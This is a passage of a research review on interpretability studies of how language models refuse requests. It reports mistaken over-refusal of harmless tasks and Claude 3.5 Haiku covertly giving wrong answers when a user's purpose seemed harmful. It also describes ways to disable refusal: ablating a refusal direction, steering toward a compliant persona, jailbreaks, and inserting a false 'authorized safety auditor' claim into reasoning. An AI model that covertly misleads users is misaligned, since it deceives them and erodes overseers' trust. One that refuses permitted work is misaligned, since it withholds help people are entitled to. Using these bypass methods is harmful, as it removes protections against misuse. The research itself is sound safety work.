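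Some of the difference between answers with and without reasoning may also come from a general loss of competence. Switching reasoning off is meant to show what the model would have chosen without deliberating, but a reasoning model that must answer with a single letter is working in an unusual way. Gemini's trouble with the rocks is one sign of this. Reblitz-Richardson found another in GPT-OSS-20B, whose forced letter matched the answer it gave in its own words only 77 percent of the time at the same reasoning setting.

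Reading a model's reasoning is not enough to show whether it changed the model's choice, because fluent moral argument can be a matter of style. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) classifies the explanations of 13 models by their stage of moral reasoning and finds nearly identical profiles across six very different dilemmas. People's reasoning varies more with the case. If a model argues in the same style whatever the problem, that style is weak evidence of how it reached its answer.

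Behavioral experiments cannot easily show when a model makes its decision. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that internal states at the first token of reasoning already differed between runs that would end in refusal and runs that would end in compliance. A model could lean one way from the start and then write several hundred words that could not change the outcome, and its answers would look the same as if those words had determined it.

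## Intervention experiments on refusal directions and circuits

Steering and ablation can show what a model's decisions depend on more directly than its answers can. Most of these experiments test how models refuse harmful requests, using models that usually answer without writing out reasoning first.

### One direction for refusal

In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues tried to find the circuit behind refusal in chat models, meaning the components that together produce it. They identified only a rough outline and turned to directions instead. In a wide range of open models, they found a single direction in the residual stream that controlled refusal. Removing it from a model's activations largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

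These results meet the causal condition, since removing the direction showed that refusal depended on it, and adding it was enough to produce a refusal. But they also made refusal look superficial and reflexive. Subtracting a single direction switched refusal off and, as Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) note in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, tended to have little effect on most benchmark scores. Adding the same direction could make a model refuse a harmless request. If a model refused to explain how to make a poison because it had worked out who might be hurt, one might expect that understanding to run through much of its processing rather than depend on a single direction.

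Removing the refusal direction can block refusal without showing whether the model weighs considerations before refusing. Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, sketch refusal as a process with three stages. The model first computes from the request whether to refuse. It then writes the result into the residual stream along the refusal direction, and later layers use that signal to produce the text of the refusal. Removing the direction interrupts the second stage, so it would block refusal however the model reached the result. To learn whether refusal involves weighing, researchers have to study what happens before the signal is written.

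### Several directions with one effect

The single direction also turned out to be a simplification. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for refusal directions by optimization instead of by averaging activations. Adding more of a direction had to make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it had to make the model answer harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones. They found whole cones of such directions. A cone is the set of vectors

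r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below 0 and at least one above it

where the b's are perpendicular to one another. Every vector in the cone controls refusal. They also found separate directions that stay unaffected when a researcher intervenes on the others, and they conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. That may be right, but an optimizer can also find directions that work when a researcher pushes on them and that the model seldom uses by itself.

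Different directions might correspond to different reasons for refusing. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed one direction for each of 11 sets of prompts. Some prompts asked for help with crimes or for hate speech. Others left out necessary information, asked for something the model cannot do or treated it as human. The cosine similarity between two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular, was typically 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for refusals on safety grounds were more similar to one another than to the rest.

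Steering along any of the 11 directions nonetheless had nearly the same effect. The test set contained 100 requests that a model should refuse and 100 that it should answer, chosen so that the unmodified model got half of each group right. Gemma-2-9B refused all 200 when steered with the direction from safety refusals, and 92 of the first group and 94 of the second when steered with the direction from incomplete requests. Accuracy stayed close to 50 percent in both cases. Steering made models refuse more often but didn't improve their ability to tell which requests to refuse, which an analogue of moral hesitation requires.

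The directions did change how the models refused. One made a model stress that it isn't human, another produced short expressions of confusion, and those from crime and hate speech produced moral judgments. Using sparse autoencoders, Joad and colleagues found a small core of features shared by all these kinds of refusal and a longer list specific to one or a few kinds. Steering forces the outcome from outside and skips the stage at which a reason could have influenced the choice, so these experiments leave open whether the reason for a refusal affects more than its wording.

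In their ablation experiments, removing the safety direction eliminated most safety refusals, but the models still declined 30 to 50 percent of the requests that were incomplete, ambiguous, impossible or addressed to a human. On another, mixed set of prompts, removing the same direction reversed at most 14 percent of refusals in any of three models, while removing a component common to all 11 kinds of refusal reversed between 70 and 87 percent. The different kinds therefore seem to have a lot in common, although a direction drawn from one kind can miss most of what they share.

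### Mistaken refusals

Mistaken refusals should help show whether a model refuses because it has recognized a danger. Some models decline to translate a question about making chlorine gas, or to rate the sentiment of a sentence about killing, although neither task helps anyone do harm. Such a model may have misjudged the request as dangerous, or it may be reacting to something else. If it misjudged the request, its internal activity should resemble that of a correct refusal.

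Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, studied refusals of harmful requests and mistaken refusals of harmless ones, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing one direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68 to 20 percent, and the model still answered ordinary harmless requests. Mistaken refusals were represented partly along other directions. When the model wrongly refused a translation, its activations were close to those for translations it performed, not to those for harmful requests it refused. The direction that separated refused from answered requests also varied by task. Its cosine similarity with the direction for harmful requests averaged 0.41, so the two overlapped only partly.

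Maskey and colleagues conclude that a single general direction is unsuitable for correcting mistaken refusals. In a direct comparison, removing it lowered mistaken refusals from 55 to 25 percent and correct refusals from 65 to 20 percent. These are relative falls of 55 and 69 percent, which is not a large difference for a single run on a dataset with only 48 mistaken refusals. A method that took the task into account eliminated the mistaken refusals but also lowered correct ones from 65 to 30 percent. The two kinds of refusal probably share part of a mechanism, and the mistaken ones probably also depend on how the model represents the task.

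No single component seems to determine whether a model refuses. Maskey and colleagues copied the output of individual attention heads from a prompt the model answered into one it wrongly refused. Even the most influential heads reversed only 3 of 49 refusals.

### A persona that blocks refusal

A refusal signal might also form inside a model without appearing in its output. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) computed a direction for a compliant persona by comparing prompts that tell the model to be compliant and prompts that tell it the opposite. Adding this direction reduced the refusal rate on 313 harmful prompts from 97.4 to 1.6 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 69.0 to 31.9 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. The persona direction was almost perpendicular to the refusal direction, so adding it did not simply cancel the refusal direction. It was also almost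 perpendicular to the assistant axis, a direction that tracks the model's default assistant character, so the result concerns compliance in particular and is little evidence about the assistant character as a whole.

Zhong and Li then tried to restore refusal in Llama by adding the refusal direction. When they added it in earlier layers, the refusal rate was still only 2.6 percent, but adding it in later layers raised the rate to as much as 65.5 percent. They conclude that the steered model still computes a refusal but the persona keeps it from being expressed. The word "downstream" in their title can mislead, because in their account the persona acts after the refusal signal has formed and determines whether it has any effect. They also cite Fabian Hildebrandt and colleagues, who treat refusal as nonlinear and find that its internal differentiation sharpens gradually across the late layers.

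In one of Zhong and Li's main results, removing the persona direction from the steered Llama restored refusal to 96.8 percent, while removing a random direction left it at 1.6 percent. This is less impressive than it looks, because they removed the direction at the same point in the network where they had just added the persona, which mostly undid their own change. Removing it later in the network is a better test, and restored refusal to 85.9 percent, or to 49.8 percent when they removed it even later.

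Zhong and Li's main comparison has no condition that removes the persona direction from an unsteered model, so it shows that a compliant persona can block refusal, but not that ordinary refusals depend on persona. Steering also degraded Llama's outputs, of which only 42 percent counted as real compliance and 56 percent were incoherent or leaked fragments of harmful information. If they are right about the mechanism, a model can represent a reason to stop and continue anyway, which would not count as hesitation.

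### What feeds the refusal signal

Lee, Breck and Arditi looked for the features that produce the refusal signal in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. They wrote three harmless requests that the model answers but comes close to refusing. These asked for a strategy for hugging a person, a laboratory experiment on new bacteria and a way to get a client to pay for a service. For each request, they calculated which early features would raise the refusal signal most if made slightly more active.

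For the hug prompt, the features that contributed most to refusal concerned sexual content, sexual violence and domination. Features for social gestures, farewells and greetings counted against refusal in the calculation. The signal seems to combine harmful and harmless readings of the request, which would be a rudimentary kind of weighing. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the three prompts were handpicked and the published steering tests on them cover only the features that promote refusal.

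In those tests, the model refused and gave a reason that matched the added feature. With a feature for infectious disease added, it warned of a "potentially dangerous pathogen." With a feature for scams added, it declined to explain how to scam people, although the user had only asked about getting paid. One reader of the post objected that a model may begin refusing first and invent a justification afterward. The experiment partly supports this objection, because the model also gave plausible reasons when Lee, Breck and Arditi added the general refusal direction, such as that hugging requires consent. A sensible explanation is therefore weak evidence about why a model refused. Better evidence is that changing a specific feature changed the decision. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models* (2025) likewise distinguishes features for harm from the refusal features they influence.

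### Tracing a refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, refused a request. They first built a replacement model that approximates Haiku's MLP layers with features. They then used it to compute an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others as the model produced a particular token. Because the graph describes the replacement model, they tested its predictions by suppressing groups of features in Haiku itself.

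One request was for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Haiku writes advertisements for either product alone, which serve as a natural control, but it refuses to advertise the mixture, which gives off a toxic gas. In the graph, features for the two products activated features for the danger of mixing them. These activated a group of features for harmful requests, which activated a group for refusing. The refusal group then promoted the "I" that typically begins Haiku's refusals. The request contains no alarming words, so a filter for such words would have missed the danger. Haiku had to combine two ordinary products with a fact about chemistry.

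*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports three interventions that show what each group of features contributed. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for the danger, Haiku complied and added a warning only after it had written the names of the chemicals itself. When they suppressed the harmful-request features but left the knowledge of the danger intact, Haiku didn't refuse outright and wrote something closer to a public safety announcement than an advertisement. When they suppressed the features that mark a conversation between a human and an assistant, Haiku warned of the danger immediately. They suspect that post-training made refusal such a strong default that it normally inhibits this warning.

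This is better evidence of sensitivity to moral content than the single direction. A relevant fact the user never mentioned changed Haiku's choice, and it still shaped the reply when the usual route to refusal was blocked. But the graph shows nothing like a comparison of the danger with the benefits of answering. If Lindsey and colleagues are right about the default, it also suppressed what was arguably the more useful response.

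To explain where the chain comes from, Lindsey and colleagues propose that a model may learn about many kinds of harm in pretraining, which post-training then connects to refusal. Features for particular harms, such as blackmail, respond mostly to ordinary text and feed more general features for harmful requests. When the team derived features from pretraining text alone, very few concerned refusal.

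#### Stopping late, and for the wrong reason

The same process can detect a harmful request too late. In one disguised request, Haiku had to assemble the word "bomb" from the initials of other words and explain how to make one. According to the graph, it produced the letters separately without first forming the concept, so nothing triggered a refusal. Features for making a bomb became active once Haiku had written that phrase. Even then, it had only about a 5 percent chance of breaking off at once, and it usually finished the sentence before refusing. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for the start of a new sentence helped it change course, so the timing of the refusal depended on grammar as well as on harm.

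Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2025) describes a mistaken refusal. Haiku answered a question about how to detect a bomb, but refused when "bomb" was spelled with spaces between the letters. It replied that it does not give advice about "creating explosives or weapons," although the question was about detection. In a longer version of this prompt, the researchers traced the word "creating" to the concept of a bomb combined with features for refusing. When they suppressed the refusal features, the sentence continued with "bomb detection" instead, correctly describing the request.

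This is rationalization on a small scale, because Haiku had already begun to refuse, and the partial refusal helped produce a false account of the request. The cause of the refusal remains unknown because the graph traced it largely to error nodes, which represent the parts of the computation that the replacement model fails to capture. Such gaps are common, and Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

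### Withholding an answer

A model can withhold help without visibly refusing, by giving a wrong answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (November 2025) traces a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Purvi Goel and colleagues wrote 129 two-choice questions, all of which Haiku answered correctly. When they added a statement before each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent.

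After the harmful statement, Haiku usually still represented the right answer but failed to use it. To check whether Haiku had come to treat the wrong answer as true, Goel and colleagues looked at a feature that marks correct answers. The feature was weaker after the harmful statement, but it was still more active on the correct option in 93 percent of cases.

The interference came before or during Haiku's selection of an answer, not from a later step that reversed a correct choice. Some attention heads normally find the correct option and carry its letter forward to the output. If a later step had flipped the choice, these heads would still have attended mainly to the correct option, but they often attended more to the wrong one.

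An attention head gives each earlier token a score by multiplying a query vector from the current position with a key vector from the earlier one. Because features add up to make these vectors, the score splits into contributions from pairs of features. In simplified form,

score = (need an answer × correct answer) + (refuse × harm detected)

The first product is positive and the second negative. To use invented numbers, the correct option might score 5 − 7 = −2, because it contains the harmful information, and the wrong option 0 − 1 = −1. The wrong option then scores higher even though Haiku represents the other as correct. Without the refusal feature, the scores become 5 and 0, so the correct option scores higher.

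Goel and colleagues ran this test on Haiku. They suppressed a single feature, which is usually active when a model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative, and accuracy returned to 93 percent. The feature hardly interacted with the one for correct answers, but its interaction with the features for harm was strongly negative, 3.4 standard deviations below the average for randomly chosen pairs. Making the wrong option look more harmful also raised accuracy, to 81 percent. In the example, that would lower the wrong option's score from −1 to, say, −4, below the correct option's −2.

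However, making the correct option look less harmful did not reliably work. Goel and colleagues suggest that Haiku may assess harm through many features across many layers, so suppressing a few would not be enough. They also ask readers to treat the results as preliminary.

#### Is this deliberation?

Haiku withholds the answer because of what the user says they will do with it, so in that limited sense the withholding works as a check on harm. Goel and colleagues asked whether it was also strategic, with Haiku reasoning in several steps about how to keep the answer from the user. The mechanism they found looks more like interference, in which a signal of harm makes the correct option harder to select and Haiku then often picks the other one.

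The average accuracy of 48.1 percent is consistent with interference, since guessing between two options gives 50 percent and a model that consistently aimed to mislead would score close to zero. A model that misled the user on half of the questions and answered the rest honestly could also average 48.1 percent, but interference is more likely because the two options had similar attention scores on most of the questions, so the model could have chosen either.

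This is a poor moral response. Haiku still gives the dangerous answer about half the time, and otherwise states something false without saying it is declining. A person who had deliberated would more likely refuse openly. Something more sophisticated may still happen earlier on, since the study explains how the harm signal affects the answer but not how Haiku decides that the user's purpose is harmful. A useful follow-up would replace the harmful statements with ones that sound just as alarming but describe a harmless purpose. If accuracy fell as much, the mechanism would be reacting to vocabulary.

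Post-training probably plays a part, because the base model answered every question correctly even after the harmful statements. Goel and colleagues do not know whether post-training created the mechanism or extended an existing one. They saw similar interactions when users described medical symptoms or asked for a fake invoice, so the mechanism may not be limited to multiple-choice tests.

### What steering and ablation can miss

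Removing a refusal direction can affect more than refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues measured performance on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models avoid common falsehoods. Removing the standard refusal direction lowered the score in all seven models they tested, for instance from 61.1 to 52.8 in Gemma-2-9B. Removing their optimized direction lowered that model's score less, to 56.7. So the standard direction carries something besides refusal, and an experimenter who removes it can't attribute every change in behavior to the loss of refusal.

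Ablating a feature can also make its role look smaller than it is. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found backup features for refusal that stay dormant until researchers suppress earlier ones. When Lindsey and colleagues studied how Haiku declines questions about unfamiliar people, they often had to change features far beyond their natural levels to see any effect, and took this as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

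Most of the open models in these experiments have between 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Haiku dates from 2024. Joad and colleagues caution that much larger models may have richer or more redundant circuits. The experiments also concern only replies to users' requests. A coding agent about to delete someone's only copy of a file may be following an innocent instruction, so it's unclear whether the mechanisms that make a model refuse to give a poison recipe would help stop it.

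## Probing studies of harm, moral content and what refusal uses

If a model refuses a request because it is harmful, its activations must distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. But a probe trained to separate the two kinds of request might detect the coming refusal instead of the harm, because models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. Several teams have therefore studied harmful requests that models answer and harmless ones that they refuse. One researcher has also asked whether refusal depends on harm alone or on moral content more broadly.

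### Harm and refusal at different tokens

Chat software adds a few formatting tokens after the user's text to mark the end of the user's turn. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the finding that chat models refused significantly fewer harmful requests when these tokens were left out. Refusal therefore seemed to form at the formatting tokens.

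They therefore compared activations at two positions, the last token of the user's instruction and the last formatting token after it. At each position, they located one cluster of harmful requests that the model refused and another of harmless requests that it answered, then checked which cluster the model's mistakes were closer to. At the last instruction token, harmful requests that the model answered were closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless requests that it refused were closer to the harmless cluster. At the last formatting token, the pattern reversed, so the activations were grouped by the model's coming response instead of by harm.

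Subtracting the mean activation for harmless instructions from the mean for harmful ones, at the last instruction token, gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found a cosine similarity of about 0.1 between this direction and the refusal direction, so the two were almost perpendicular. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *HARC* that the two directions in Llama-3.1-8B were most alike around layer 12 and diverged in the late layers. They saw the same pattern in five model families.

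#### A test that separates the two directions

Adding either the harm direction or the refusal direction to a harmless request made models refuse it, so refusal alone cannot show what each direction represents. To separate the two, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A model that saw the request as harmful should then answer "Certainly", while one that was only inclined to refuse should answer "No".

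For a request to make a cake, the model normally answered "No." Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly," while adding the refusal direction left it at "No." For a request to make a bomb, the model normally answered "Certainly." Either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No." The harmfulness direction therefore changed the answer as a change in judgment would, while the refusal direction pushed it toward "No" for both requests.

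Zhao and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgment of harm unchanged. The cake example is weak evidence for this, because a direction that simply makes the word "No" more likely would produce that answer whatever the model had computed about harm. A reader of the online post of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* asked whether "No" counts as a refusal when it correctly answers a question. The reply was that the direction may work shallowly, by directly eliciting words the model uses to refuse. A version with neutral answer labels, such as A and B, would show whether the judgment stays the same.

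The effect of the harmfulness direction may also vary by model. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, repeated the test and reversed 33 percent of replies in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, a first attempt reversed 23 percent, but a better-controlled attempt that matched the size of the added vector reversed none.

### How a model can register harm and still comply

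For a model to refuse, information about harm at the end of the instruction has to influence the later tokens where refusal takes shape. If something interferes, the model can comply even while the harm signal remains strong. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal high. They also found that further training a model to accept harmful instructions had little effect on how it internally separated them from harmless ones.

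Zhao and colleagues used the harm signal to build a monitor that classifies a request by the cluster its activations fall into. On jailbreaks that use persuasion, the monitor was 75 percent accurate with Qwen2's activations, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content.

Some jailbreaks suppress the harm signal. Chua and colleagues compared three attacks on Llama-3.1-8B. Giving the model an unrestricted persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal active, while hiding the request in computer code suppressed both. Rewording the request suppressed the harm signal but left the refusal signal active. The model still complied with the reworded requests, so an active refusal signal is not always enough to produce a refusal.

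Chua and colleagues also measured the harm and refusal signals during the first 32 tokens of the response. With the persona and the reworded requests, both signals were strong by then, but the model kept answering. Claude 3.5 Haiku behaved similarly when it recognized the bomb request only after starting to answer, though it eventually stopped. Chua and colleagues then trained models so that the two signals rise together.

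### The same harm in another language

Translating a dangerous request changes its wording but not its danger, so translation is a natural test of stability. Models often fail this test, complying in one language with a request they would refuse in another. When a model complies, either it doesn't recognize the harm in that language, or it recognizes the harm and still doesn't refuse.

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested these explanations in Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using harmful and harmless prompts in 23 languages. They grouped the languages by how much text each contributes to a large archive of web pages. The models refused 87.9 percent of harmful prompts in the ten best-represented languages and 43.9 percent in the six least-represented, which include Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba. Qwen's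 refusal rate fell the most, from 85.6 to 28.8 percent.

To check whether the models still encoded the harm, Aziz and colleagues computed a harm direction from the ten best-represented languages and scored prompts in other languages along it. They measured how often a random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one, which would be 50 percent if the scores carried no information. The figure was above 85 percent in most languages, including several with few refusals.

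However, harmful prompts scored lower in the least-represented languages. As an invented example, suppose a model refuses when the score passes 7, and English prompts average 10 if they are harmful and 2 if they are harmless. If the averages in Swahili are 6 and −2, the two kinds are just as far apart, but most harmful prompts no longer reach the cutoff. In support of this explanation, Aziz and colleagues found that adding the harm direction back made the models refuse more often, and that the less-represented languages needed a larger addition.

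They then built a classifier and calibrated it on 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each language. It added the direction to prompts it identified as harmful and removed it from the rest. Refusals of harmful prompts in the six least-represented languages rose from 43.9 to 67.2 percent, and refusals of harmless prompts rose from 9.8 to 12.7 percent. A low score explains some of the remaining failures less well. In Qwen, the classifier had correctly flagged 67.8 percent of the harmful prompts that the model still did not refuse, so adding the direction was not enough in those cases. In Gemma, that share was only 6.3 percent, and most of the remaining failures were classification errors.

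Aziz and colleagues took their direction from the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues had found refusal represented more than harm. The direction therefore probably mixes the two. Consistent with this, removing it from Qwen brought refusals of harmful prompts close to zero.

#### Sarvam-30B

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, avoided most of this problem by measuring harm and refusal separately. They studied Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages. It is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through a few of its many specialized subnetworks. They used 100 malicious prompts, each with a benign twin, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. For each language, they computed a harm direction from the model's activations on the prompts and a refusal direction by comparing responses that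 refused with responses that complied.

In layer 11 of 19, the English harm direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 with the Indian-language directions, which averaged 0.95 with one another. A probe for the prompt's language was 99.6 percent accurate in layer 1 but only 40 percent accurate in layer 11, where chance is 17 percent. In the middle of the network, then, Sarvam represents harm in a form that depends little on the language.

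The refusal direction was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction in every layer, and the difference between refusing and complying grew until the last layer. The overlap between the experts most strongly associated with harm in English and those in the Indian languages fell from 0.43 in layer 11 to 0.03 in the last layer, where 1 means identical sets and 0 means no overlap. Kompella and Mahajan suggest this may be why refusal can fail in one language and work in another, since a shared harm signal goes to different experts in each.

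Adding the harm direction in layer 10 at every step of generation made Sarvam refuse 65 percent of the malicious prompts it had answered in Indian languages, compared with about 13 percent for a random direction of the same size. It made Sarvam refuse only 4 percent of benign prompts. When the direction was added in a single pass through the network, its effect on the refusal words had vanished by the last layer. In this reasoning model, harm seems to influence refusal gradually through the text the model writes, rather than all at once at the end of the prompt.

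#### A failure to act?

Both teams conclude that the models detect harm but fail to act on it. The evidence partly supports this. Information about harm is present, and it can produce a refusal when researchers strengthen it, which would be hard to explain if the model hadn't detected the harm at all. But a weak signal is partly a failure of recognition. A cosine of 0.90 means that two languages use nearly the same direction, but it doesn't measure how strong the signal is in each. In Sarvam, harmful and benign prompts were 37.4 units apart in English and only 22 to 25 in the Indian languages, and a harm probe was about 7 percentage points more accurate in English. Adding more of the harm direction restores refusal, which also suggests that there was too little of it before.

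A model that doesn't refuse harmful requests may need only recalibration if it already has the information about harm. Otherwise, it needs to learn that information. Aziz and colleagues' few dozen examples per language probably wouldn't have worked if the models had lacked the information entirely.

### Does refusal draw on moral understanding?

A model could detect harm without using much else it has learned about right and wrong. A person deliberating about a request might also consider whether it involves betraying a friend or treating people unfairly. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson asks whether refusal depends on this broader moral content. Most of the work is on OLMo-3-7B, whose developer has released snapshots from throughout its training.

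Reblitz-Richardson first looked for moral content by comparing the model's activations on morally loaded and neutral text from three sources. In one illustrative pair, a woman returns the extra change a cashier gave her by mistake, while in the neutral version she counts her change. Each source's comparison gave one direction in the model's activations, and Reblitz-Richardson calls the set of all combinations of these three directions the moral subspace. A probe separated moral from neutral text perfectly at every stage tested. The paper calls this moral comprehension, a generous term because recognizing that a sentence concerns honesty is easier than working out what honesty requires.

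The moral subspace formed early in pretraining. Its cosine similarity to its final pretrained state was 0.869 after 1,000 steps and 0.999 by the end. The first stage of post-training then rotated it by about 40 degrees, reducing the similarity to 0.757, and later stages did not rotate it further.

Refusal developed differently. The refusal direction in the finished model had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its nearest precursor in the pretrained model, the direction that separated harmful from harmless requests at the same point in the prompt. This is about twice what Reblitz-Richardson would expect by chance, so a weak precursor existed. The 0.155 should be compared with 0.757 rather than 0.999, because 0.999 describes change within pretraining only. That gap is still large, but part of it may arise because the directions were measured at the formatting token just before the reply,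 which presumably has little established role in a model not yet trained to chat.

#### The patching test

Two directions can be unrelated in geometry and still influence each other through the network, so Reblitz-Richardson also ran a causal test. It used pairs of requests with similar wording, such as one for help embezzling an employer's funds and one for help managing them honestly. Copying activations from one request into the other shifts the model's internal signal for refusal, and the same method can shift its signal for approving or disapproving in a moral judgment. Reblitz-Richardson then copied only the part of the activations that lies along the k most important moral directions, and computed

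R(k) = shift from copying k moral directions ÷ shift from copying everything

In OLMo-3, R did not rise in the same way for refusal and judgment as k grew, which suggests that refusal does not draw on moral content as broadly as judgment does.

| Moral directions copied (k) | R for judgment | R for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

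Adding more moral directions kept increasing the effect on judgment, but the effect on refusal stopped growing after the third. Copying a single harm direction reproduced 0.33 of the effect on refusal, about as much as any number of moral directions. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 responds to harm and makes little use of the moral content that judgment uses. If so, refusal would fail part of the moral content condition, because it would respond to one morally relevant fact but not to most of the others.

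If the harm direction accounts for a third of the effect on refusal, about two thirds comes from something not yet identified. Some of that may be information about harm that a single direction can't capture. *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, a study of the same model's training, found that the directions for different kinds of harm share a region of activation space but remain distinct. Zhao and colleagues likewise report that harm directions can differ between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent.

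The evidence is also thin, resting on 42 pairs of requests, 23 from an original run and 19 from a replication. In a related comparison, moral content accounted for 0.21 more of the effect on judgment than of the effect on refusal, but the 95 percent interval ran from −0.07 to 0.39, so the difference could be zero. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that about 140 pairs would settle it. The leveling off of refusal is better supported because it appeared in both sets of pairs. But the replication added no new measurements of judgment, and the 19 new pairs were inconclusive by themselves.

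The test also measured an internal signal rather than actual refusals. OLMo-3 rarely refused requests of this type. On a series of similar requests, from setting a household budget to laundering money, it refused only about 17 percent of the worst ones. It therefore may not be a good guide to what refusal relies on in models that refuse reliably.

Another experiment suggests that judgment and refusal are not fully separate even in OLMo-3. Removing the judgment direction from the model's activations raised refusals from 62 to 74 out of 100 harmful requests, while removing random directions changed nothing. But removing the refusal direction in the same way unexpectedly raised refusals too, to 78, which makes both results hard to interpret.

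#### Three models that differ

Llama-3.1-8B gave the opposite result. In layer 12, copying moral content reproduced 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgment, while the harm direction alone reproduced 0.59 of the effect on refusal. Llama's refusals therefore seem to draw on broad moral content. Removing the refusal direction also lowered Llama's accuracy on moral judgments from 75 to 60 percent, which supports this interpretation, while removing random directions of the same size had almost no effect. Removing the refusal direction from OLMo-3 hardly affected its moral judgment.

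The sharp split between judgment and refusal in OLMo-3 depends partly on the layer measured. Reblitz-Richardson used layer 16 for OLMo-3 but layer 12 for Llama, because Llama's refusal seemed to be settled before layer 16. When OLMo-3 was also measured in layer 12, the figures were 0.43 for refusal and 0.53 for judgment, a much smaller gap than in layer 16. Llama still drew on far more moral content than OLMo-3 did.

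In Qwen2.5-7B, moral content reproduced 0.54 of the effect on refusal, more than the 0.38 for harm alone, so the model's refusals probably use something beyond a single harm signal. With only 19 pairs, Reblitz-Richardson could not tell whether the refusals use as much moral content as the model's judgments do.

For GPT-OSS-20B, the evidence about harm is only correlational. During the model's reasoning, its refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.49 with the harm direction and 0.13 with the rest of the moral content. Changing the reasoning, however, changed whether the model refused. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted an argument against answering, the model refused all seven of the harmless requests tested. An argument for answering led it to comply with 6 of 10 harmful requests that it otherwise refused, and with 5 of 10 in a repeat.

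Text in the reasoning can therefore change this model's choice, as moral deliberation requires. But the published examples of the inserted passages state a conclusion as well as considerations, for instance that the safe action is to decline, so the model may have been following a verdict instead of weighing an argument. The model's responsiveness to inserted text is also a weakness when the argument is false. One passage claimed that the user was an authorized safety auditor, and anyone able to insert text into the reasoning could make such a claim.

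Reblitz-Richardson hypothesizes that models whose refusals use less moral content may settle on a refusal later, or in a way that is easier to reverse. The models also differ in size, developer and type of training, any of which could explain the pattern.

### Other evidence on moral representations

Independent work supports the claim that moral content forms in pretraining. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models from four families, seven before post-training and seven after. They used moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They computed a direction for each concern from short scenarios and tested it on Reddit posts that people had labeled. In all seven pretrained models, all five directions separated relevant posts from a baseline of ordinary social norms.

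The separation was often modest, which is a reason for caution about the perfect probe scores on OLMo-3. Everyday posts are messier than matched sentences, so a model's moral content is presumably harder to read from them. Still, when Yu and colleagues steered models along these directions, the models' answers to a moral questionnaire shifted as expected in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation.

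Their results also make it harder to describe post-training as a single rotation, because its effects differed between models. Post-training made the care foundation easier to separate in Llama-3.1-8B but made all five foundations harder to separate in Qwen2.5-7B. It also made steering more effective in Llama-3.1-8B and less effective in the Qwen models. These differences would fit with Llama's refusals using more moral content than other models' refusals do, but Yu and colleagues did not test refusal.

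*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), also by Reblitz-Richardson, examines conflicts between moral concerns. The directions it finds for moral dilemmas partly combine the directions for the two concerns involved, but most of their variation is specific to the conflict. Reblitz-Richardson interprets this as a representation of the tension itself, before any verdict. Deliberation would need something like this to work on, but the finding alone doesn't show whether the model uses it to decide.

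Steering experiments come closer to answering that question. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) identifies separate directions for rules and consequences in a Qwen model, and steering along one of them shifted the model's moral judgments about 2.3 times as much as steering along random directions. Rewriting the question to emphasize rules instead of consequences had an effect of similar size. The directions may therefore represent how a question is framed rather than a weighing of rules against outcomes.

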